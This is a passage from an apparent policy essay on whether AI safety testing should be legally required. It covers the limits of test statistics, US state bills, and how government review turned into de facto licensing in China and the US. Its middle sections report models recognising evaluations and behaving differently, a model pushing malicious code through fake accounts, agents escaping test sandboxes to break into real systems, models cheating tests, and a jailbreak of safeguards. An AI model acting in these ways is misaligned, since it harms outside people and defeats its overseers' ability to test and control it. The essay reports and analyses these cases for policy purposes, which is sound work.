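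Lofgren's main point would apply to almost any version of the law. Even if Congress passed a federal law that limited liability and exempted modified models, someone would still have to decide whether a test result was good enough. Her letter opposes making much depend on tests, but not running them. Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom the following week, and Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill.

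An early draft exempted developers who could determine, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce also objected to this, pointing out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly committee agreed and removed the exemption.

### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September but did not object to testing. He mainly objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also disliked that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted."

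Senator Scott Wiener thought Newsom's veto message was contradictory. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, he complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Newsom could have answered that a law can cover harmless large models while missing dangerous small ones. But Newsom's preferred alternative, evaluating a system's actual risks, would also require someone to test systems, probably more of them than SB 1047 covered.

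Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 also casts doubt on how much the threshold mattered. Like the bill he had vetoed a year earlier, SB 53 selects models by computing power, but it leaves out that bill's direct duty to assess each model, its ban on unreasonably risky releases and its largest penalties. He may have changed his mind about thresholds after hearing from his expert group, or he may have minded them less because the duties attached to them were lighter.

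SB 53 passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Opposition in the Assembly had roughly halved since SB 1047, while the Senate vote had hardly changed. An election between the two bills replaced some members, so the votes are only weak evidence that legislators prefer disclosure to testing.

### OpenAI's change of position

In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, two years after opposing SB 1047. This is less of a reversal than it looks, because the company had told Wiener in 2024 that it wanted federal regulation and so could say that Congress had been slow.

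OpenAI's view of mandatory rules has changed more. The federal measures it praised in 2024 were mostly voluntary commitments and support for public institutions. The three bills it endorsed concerned the AI Safety Institute, access to research resources, and AI education. That year, it also reached its first testing agreement with the institute in the same month that it opposed SB 1047, a state bill that would have required it to test its own models. By 2026 it was asking for binding rules.

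A company might make such a request because it has become more worried about its models, wants its competitors to bear the same costs, or prefers one federal law to a growing number of state laws, especially if the federal law overrides them. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, distrusts the industry's support for regulation and argued, in response to Dario Amodei, that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. If he is right, the largest companies' agreement on a bill is a reason to read it more carefully.

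### Doing something and being made to do it

People can approve of safety testing and still oppose a law that requires it, just as someone who gives blood every year may oppose compulsory donation. This weakens the argument that such a law would be uncontroversial because developers already test their models, even critics of licensing approve of testing, and the public wants safety rules. A developer that tests voluntarily can postpone a test, change its scope or stop cooperating with a tester it no longer trusts. Under a legal duty, it loses some of that freedom and risks a penalty for doing the work badly, and the legislature can add further conditions later.

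Wiener had a good reply to this. After the veto, he pointed out that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable", and a company that intends to keep its promise gives up little when the promise becomes binding. Several developers have since weakened their own safety pledges, which supports his point. A company that signed the commitments can't easily argue that testing is impossible or ruinously expensive. The commitments are therefore better evidence that a testing requirement is feasible than that the companies have agreed to be legally bound by one.

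Agreement on the six rules ends in different places.

| Rule | Evidence of agreement | Where agreement ends |
|---|---|---|
| Self-testing duty | Leading developers have promised to test, and EU law requires it | California, New York and Illinois stopped short of a direct duty |
| Disclosure duty | Three state laws, and 89% of adults in Verasight's poll | Trump revoked the federal duty to report test results |
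| Independent testing duty | Developers hire outside testers, and 89% of adults want independent review | California made outside assessment optional, and Illinois requires only an audit |
| Government access duty | Five developers have agreements with CAISI, and Castro and Loesel support its work | Loesel wants the arrangement to stay voluntary |
| Approval requirement | Demis Hassabis proposes it as a later step | Castro and Loesel oppose it, and a White House adviser ruled out formal licensing |
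| Blocking power | 80% of adults in Verasight's poll, and Amodei | No American law in force gives officials an express power to block a frontier model after a failed test |

The companies and the critics of licensing mostly disagree with supporters of a testing law about whether testing should be compulsory. About two-thirds of voters chose required review over voluntary review. A legislator who wants to make CAISI's tests compulsory can cite those voters, but cannot fairly cite CAISI's agreements, because the companies signed those voluntarily.

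## What a test result can and cannot establish

Passing a safety test does not establish that an AI model is safe, although voters who want required testing presumably expect it to. A pass supports a weaker conclusion, partly for statistical reasons that apply to any product and partly because AI models are unusually hard to test.

### The statistics of a clean test

Suppose the imaginary company sends its model 1,000 requests for help with attacking a hospital network, and its new safeguards block every one. This does not show that the safeguards never fail. If they fail on a fraction p of such requests, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm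 of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, a billion similar requests would produce three million failures. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 trials can't establish that. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion clean trials. A fault that appears once in a million requests has a 0.1% chance of turning up in 1,000 trials, but would appear about a thousand times in a billion uses.

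Whether a 0.3% failure rate is good enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. It would be fine if a failure meant a rude reply, but it is much less reassuring for a safeguard against attackers, who can try again. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through after about 230 attempts and a 95% chance after 1,000.

Expensive tests leave more doubt because testers can run them only a few times. The British testers gave Mythos Preview ten attempts to take over their simulated company network. A model that failed all ten could still have a success rate of up to about 26%.

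A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks it. One working exploit proves that a model can write one, however many other attempts failed.

### Why real use is not like the test

The bound of 3/n assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the company had written only 50 different requests and sent each one 20 times. If the model always responds to the same request in the same way, n is effectively 50, and the bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

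The formula also holds only if the trials are a fair sample of later use. The company's staff wrote the test requests, but attackers will look for requests the staff didn't think of and share any that work. Ordinary customers will also connect the model to software that the staff never tried. The bound doesn't cover these cases, so even a very large test with no failures can be badly misleading.

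Researchers have made some progress on the problem of scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. They estimated the probability that a query would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. A query that looks harmless after one try may produce a harmful answer once in every few hundred tries.

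Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so they took the ten highest from a small test and extended the trend. For requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

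A factor of ten is a wide margin for a regulator, but far better than treating a clean test as proof of no risk. The method still depends on representative tests, because its forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. The simulated attackers in the study also did not adapt to the model's answers.

### Scores that depend on how the tester asks

Developers often test a model by itself, but customers use it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, splits up its tasks or has it check its own work. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers.

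Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which breaks a question into parts and gives each part to a separate copy of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. The copies usually did not receive the multiple-choice options, so they answered as if the question were open-ended.

This average hid large differences between models. One benchmark measured sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user regardless of the facts. On the same questions, the scaffold that splits up tasks lowered the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. A regulator could not have predicted either model's result from the average or from testing the other model.

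In a separate experiment with 4,400 evaluations, Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Models scored about 5 points higher on social bias and almost 20 points higher on sycophancy when the questions were open-ended. The format also changed the sycophancy ranking, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first in multiple choice and Opus 4.6 first in the open-ended version.

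These shifts do not mean that the models became safer when the answer options were removed, because part of the gap comes from the scoring. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras gives the example of a model that scores 90% on a bias benchmark and 99% on the same questions without the options. If the law required 95%, the regulator's choice of format would decide whether the company's model passed, whatever caused the gap.

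Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be anywhere from useless to very reliable. He concludes that such a score should not decide whether a developer releases a model.

His benchmarks covered bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and unnecessary refusals, not cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some tests of dangerous abilities are less prone to this problem, because an exploit either works or doesn't. But comparisons of models' safeguards have a similar weakness. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research showing that when one model seems easier to break than another, the difference often comes from how researchers measured it, not from the attacks.

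### Models that suspect a test

A behavioural test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

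That figure doesn't show whether suspecting a test changed the model's behavior, because a model can consider the possibility and still do exactly what it would have done anyway. Anthropic's own audit of the model came closer to measuring an effect. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

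A regulator would most want to know whether a model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test, and by how much. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic barely estimated either. If Anthropic had found that suspicion of a test halved the rate of bad behaviour, a regulator could roughly correct for it by doubling the measured rate. Without such an estimate, the regulator doesn't know whether to adjust the rate up or down.

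An incident in July 2026 led to a dispute about how to interpret test results. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access and without Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

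The model's bad behaviour is easier to interpret than the later good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If a developer dismissed every bad result that came with such reasoning, its models would almost never fail a test.

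### From test scores to real harm

Tests can also exaggerate a danger, because a model that answers questions well may still give an attacker little practical help. Two studies published in February 2026 gave novices access to AI models for biology tasks and got quite different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which novices worked only on computers, reports that access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The models helped on every set of tasks except a long-form virology test, where novices with and without them did about equally well.

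In the other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use ordinary internet resources, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use.

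Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. The models sometimes gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial does not rule out that the models helped. There were only nine successes, so the results are compatible with anything from the models making success about a quarter as likely to making it more than two and a half times as likely. People with AI models also got further on average and had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range included a small reduction.

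A law banning any model that greatly improved novices' scores on computer-based biology tasks might have kept these models off the market, even though they made little difference in the laboratory. But legislators could not safely apply the laboratory result to today's models. The tested models dated from mid-2025, and Anthropic now assumes that its strongest models can help people with basic training make known weapons. The participants were also novices, so the trial provides little evidence of how much a model would help an expert.

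The better test was also much slower. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, so it would not fit into the 30 days that Demis Hassabis proposes for testing before release. A rule that gives testers a few weeks will in practice require mostly computer-based tests, which give less direct evidence about the harm that legislators want to prevent.

### No agreed measure for loss of control

Researchers can score a hacking test by counting the systems a model breaks into, and a biology trial by counting the people who finish a task. They have no comparable measure of how likely a model is to escape its operators' control. They can test its ability to do AI research, its willingness to deceive, or its success at getting out of a sandbox, but they have not agreed on how to combine these results or what score would be too high. Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier AI risk management in general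 lacks a stable scientific consensus, and they attribute this to the pace of technical change.

Evaluators rely heavily on judgement. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) assessed whether the model could automate AI research, which could speed up other dangers. METR concluded that the model was substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. It based this mainly on one research task, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in and an interview with a researcher. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final version.

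This was a reasonable way to assess something that nobody can yet measure well, and METR was open about its doubts. But another evaluator could reasonably have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence, which would be a serious problem if the law attached a large penalty to one of those conclusions.

Even simpler behaviour is hard to count. AISI used an automated monitor to look for models that cheat in its tests, and checked the monitor against examples people had found by hand. The monitor may still miss some cases, so AISI treats its counts as a lower bound. Cheating also makes ability scores less reliable, since a model may reach the right answer without the skill the test is supposed to measure.

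Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is hard to apply to loss of control because there is not yet a standardised protocol for testing for that risk. Providers can comply by using the best methods available, but their results will be hard to compare.

### Testing too late

A law that required testing only before release would have allowed Anthropic to let its staff use Mythos Preview for most of six weeks before testing it, although Anthropic chose to start testing earlier.

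Some models are never released. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 break-in attributes most of the activity to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. A duty to test that begins when a company plans a release might never have applied to that model. A legislature could avoid this gap by requiring tests before wide internal use, as California's SB 1047 would have done for most purposes, or at set points during training.

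The drawback of earlier testing is that the developer may change the model afterwards. METR published its summary on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot. The public learns more about the product they will use from a test close to release, but by then staff have been using earlier versions. Developers would need to test at both times to cover the dangers of both internal use and public release. They would also have to repeat some tests whenever they gave a released model new tools, since Gringras's results suggest that a score for one configuration may not hold for another.

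### Tests that cause harm

The OpenAI break-in happened during a safety test of its models' hacking skills, which OpenAI ran with some safeguards switched off. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says this was a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. GPT-5.6 Sol took part along with the internal research model.

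METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which AI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI could have acted sooner. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

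Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built all of the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth, a January 2026 break-in to a real system during one of Anthropic's own safety tests. The company discovered it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

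The government's testers at AISI also had a test go wrong when Mythos 5 targeted a real software project. They had deliberately allowed internet access in the test, as they normally did at the time. AISI (2026) reports that the incident did no real-world harm. The institute has since tightened its sandboxes and monitoring, and now argues that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

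A law that requires more tests will lead more organisations to run powerful models without their usual safeguards. Some of them will have less experience than OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI, and even those three let a model reach real systems. This is a good reason for any testing law to set security standards for testers, including government testers, but a weaker reason to avoid testing. A model that attacks real targets when a sandbox fails might do the same for a customer who gives it internet access, and without testing, the company would learn about the danger from the victim.

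### Better tests, if someone pays for them

Imperfect tests still find real dangers, as they did with Mythos Preview, so a test can be worth running even if it cannot prove a model safe. If a test has a 60% chance of detecting a dangerous ability, developers who run it will miss four dangerous models in ten, but without any test they may miss all ten.

More time and access could also reduce many of the weaknesses described here. Charnock and colleagues explain that outside testers are less likely to miss a dangerous ability if they can examine a model's internal workings. More time also lets them repeat and correct their tests, which makes them less likely to exaggerate a dangerous ability. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that questioning a model from the outside may be enough for a minor update,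 while a large jump in ability may justify full access to the model and comprehensive information about it.

Supporters of a testing duty can argue that lawmakers should not wait for good tests, because a legal requirement would help get them funded. No single developer has much reason to fund an eight-week laboratory trial whose results would also help its competitors. If the law required evidence of that quality from all large developers, they could share the cost.

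Whether a testing law leads to better tests depends on what the law rewards. A company that only has to pass "a safety test" will prefer a cheap one that it expects to pass, and testing firms that want its business may supply one. Companies would demand better tests only if a regulator or court could reject weak evidence. Some improvements happen without legal pressure, including the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic.

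### What the law can rely on tests for

Current tests are good enough to serve as warnings. When a model breaks into a simulated hospital network, officials can tell hospitals to update their software before they know exactly how well the model would do against a real network. If the test exaggerated the danger, the updates will still have been useful, just earlier than necessary.

Test results can also support a disclosure duty, as long as developers publish enough for others to interpret the score. A report that a model refused 94% of harmful requests means little unless it gives the number and type of requests, how the tester scored the answers, the software around the model, and any signs that the model detected that it was being tested. A developer could give the details that would help attackers only to officials and publish the rest.

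A rule that uses tests to trigger safeguards can work even when the results are inconclusive. If a legislature adopted the approach Anthropic took with Claude Opus 4, uncertainty in the tests would lead to more protection. However, some models would carry unnecessary safeguards, which might block legitimate work in biology or cybersecurity.

Stopping a release requires stronger evidence than milder measures do, because a mistaken decision does more harm. If a model can successfully attack a realistic network, that is fairly good evidence of danger. A high score on a biology quiz is much weaker evidence, because the mid-2025 models gave novices little help in the laboratory.

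Present tests are least useful for certifying that a model is safe. The certifier would need to show that dangerous behaviour is very rare, even in configurations customers have not yet built and against attackers who have not yet tried, and the model may act differently when a situation looks like a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that evidence outsiders cannot check, even in confidence, should not be used to support a claim that a model falls below a danger threshold or is fit for release. For the imaginary company's model, a certifier could accurately state that the safeguards blocked 1,000 requests of a stated kind, in a stated configuration, on a stated date. A hospital that received this certificate would still need to defend its own network.

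## Testing and political control over which models are released

Test results are often inconclusive, so someone has to decide what they mean. Critics of required testing fear that whoever decides will gain a power that has little to do with safety. An official who can use a test result to delay a release can ask the developer for almost anything in return for approval. Turner Loesel opposes approval requirements for this reason.

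Suppose each day of delay costs the imaginary company $5 million in sales it can't recover. An official holds up its model because of an ambiguous hacking score, and hints that the review would go faster if the chatbot were politer about the president. The company's lawyers are certain it would win in court, but a ruling would take 90 days, and the delay would cost $450 million. The company does better to accept any demand that costs less than that, so the official doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous or even make an explicit threat. If the court ruled within ten days, the company would give up at most $50 million.

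This leverage depends on officials being able to delay a release, so the objection applies much more to some testing rules than to others. A law that requires approval or lets officials block a release gives them the leverage in the example, unless it limits what they may ask for and how long they may take. A duty to give the government access gives officials that leverage only for the period the law allows, and duties to self-test or disclose give them almost none.

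### How a review can turn into a permit

Critics also argue that the milder rules become stricter over time. A government might begin by asking to see new models while leaving companies free to refuse. Most companies agree because refusing looks bad, and they start to plan their launches around the review. Then one company releases a model that officials dislike, and the government uses some other legal power to punish it. The next company asks for permission before it launches. After this happens a few times, officials talk about "approving" models and everyone treats a launch without their approval as reckless, although the legislature has never voted to require a licence.

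Each step is plausible but not inevitable. American carmakers have certified their own cars for decades without the regulator turning its tests into a permit. Looking at governments that have tried reviewing AI models makes it easier to judge whether such a review would also stop short of becoming a permit.

### China's filing system

China has required security assessments of chatbots since 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services with six other agencies, and they took effect on 15 August that year. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt laboratories that only do research. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC.

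Formally, this is a filing requirement, not an approval requirement. The Chinese text uses the word for putting something on record (*bei'an*), not the word for a licence (*xuke*). Under the earlier rules on algorithms that Article 17 refers to, a provider files within ten working days *after* its service starts. Chinese law also guards against the drift from filing to licensing that critics describe. The Administrative Licensing Law bars ministries from creating licences through their own rules, and a State Council regulation in force since 2020 forbids officials to run a licence disguised as a filing or registration.

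In practice, companies wait for clearance. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when the regulator cleared it along with several rivals. The CAC has since run a separate filing process for generative AI services. Providers complete it through the CAC's provincial offices before they launch. The CAC's public list of services that have passed had 302 entries by the end of 2024.

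The tests are unusually specific. A national standards committee set them out in February 2024 in the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, and a national standard with much the same tests followed in 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. The first eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or damaging the country's image. Others cover discrimination, trade secrets and privacy. None of the 31 is specifically about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

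The provider, or a firm it hires, writes at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the eight political and public-order risks. It then draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a third set, which includes acceptable questions about China's political system and history, so a provider can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything. A company that builds its service on someone else's model must choose one that has already been filed.

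Officials also run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the CAC was testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies with batches of questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company in Hangzhou told the paper that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that it had taken months to pass.

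So registration did become approval in practice, despite a published rule against disguised licences. This is good evidence for the critics' account of how a review changes, but weaker evidence that safety testing leads to political control, because political control was one of the purposes from the start. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers to uphold core socialist values, and the Chinese state was censoring the internet long before it tested chatbots. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang also argues, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, that Chinese regulators have been far more lenient towards the AI industry than their strict-looking rules suggest. Hundreds of services have cleared the process. China shows how a government that wants political control can use a test to exert it, but a country that starts by testing for hacking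 skills may not go on to do the same.

### The American order of June 2026

The United States is a better test of the drift argument because its government began by promising not to license models. According to O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a signing ceremony over worries that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Some of his officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

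The rejected May draft allowed the government up to 90 days to review a model, according to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order set 30.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days, and may work with it to choose "trusted partners" who get a covered model early. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

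These terms protect developers less than they seem to. The 30 days run until the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, which may be well before public release, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access. Section 3(c) keeps officials from using that section to create a licence, but a later clause preserves every power that agencies already had under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order "voluntary in form" and drew attention to its government-managed review window.

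### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after the order, and Mythos 5 to a limited group. Several people quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the government had told the company that this would be the order's first test case. Before the launch, Anthropic had concluded that Fable's safeguards were extremely difficult to break. Within days of the release, AI experts at Amazon found a jailbreak, which administration officials said unlocked the full hacking abilities that the safeguards were supposed to block.

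On 12 June the Commerce Department banned any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Sobhan noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* records that Anthropic shut off both models for all users worldwide the same day. A company with a mass-market product can't easily check each customer's nationality, so the ban in effect applied to everyone.

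The two sides give different accounts of the hours before the ban. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless and slow to take the problem seriously, and that this had damaged the government's trust in the company. A person close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic said publicly that it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

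Outsiders can't easily tell who was right about the danger. But according to the official, people in the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House felt that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging with them more deeply. By that account, the decision depended partly on the company's attitude, which a developer can't check against a published standard before a launch.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let a selected group of organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that their talks had made "significant progress". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to watch for and fix security problems, tell officials about malicious use, and help write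 standards for later models.

All three conditions concern safety or security, so they don't show that officials extracted an unrelated favour. But Lutnick described the outcome in terms that suggest licensing, writing that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), which quoted him, said it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department.

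### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

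As far as the public knows, no export control or other order backed the request, so OpenAI could in principle have refused. But it had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight, and the limited preview delayed its own broad launch by only about two weeks. Most companies would have agreed. In the critics' account, this is the step at which a developer starts asking the government before a release. It came 24 days after the government promised, in an order, that there would be no licensing.

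### The framework nobody outside may read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework for reviewing models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that on 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. The next day staff went through the document with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it and would give the details only to participating companies. The order did not require publication. It made the hacking benchmarks secret, but the framework is unclassified.

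The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) criticised a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework" whose criteria and trusted partners the public would never learn. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework's release, as Gold reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026).

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates against abuses of executive power, sued for the documents on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that this secrecy matters more than the routine kind because courts can't review a decision they can't identify, a company left out of the trusted partners can't find out why, and Congress can't oversee a programme whose legal basis nobody has stated. The complaint adds that independent evaluators can't tell whether the government tests for failures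 like the one that let OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. A complaint presents one side's case, but the government has done little to rebut it. The government soon handed over 132 pages, almost entirely redacted, which Marcus published.

*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in October, when two Democratic senators asked how far the industry had influenced it. The administration had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, but it then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

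In public, the White House has presented a lighter approach. On 30 September, six developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a joint commitment to independent audits and robust internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this to mean the country would stick to self-regulation. The question about the framework remains open, because a company can promise to hire auditors while officials still decide privately when it may release a model.

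### The testers move closer to the White House

Political control would be harder if the people who test models had some independence from the politicians who want things from AI companies. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has been losing that independence. In June officials told it to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

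By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the White House planned to take three of its senior officials. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, added that six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre. In November the Associated Press found that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, a story PBS News published as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

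The explanation may be mundane, since a White House official cited coordination problems and several agencies share responsibility for the order. But when CAISI published its evaluations, outsiders could compare the government's findings with its decisions. If the White House held back a model now, outsiders would have to rely on its account of what the testers found.

### Licence or emergency measure

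Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, takes a darker view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but he thinks the steps together amount to one because the administration now sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when a model can be released to the public. He also sees the export controls as a threat to every developer that might otherwise refuse a request.

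Conner mostly worries about what could follow. Officials might name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. A president could hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a competitor his family has invested in. Or the government might secretly demand changes to a model's answers about politics, which Conner finds easy to imagine after an executive order against "woke AI". He offers no evidence that any of this has happened.

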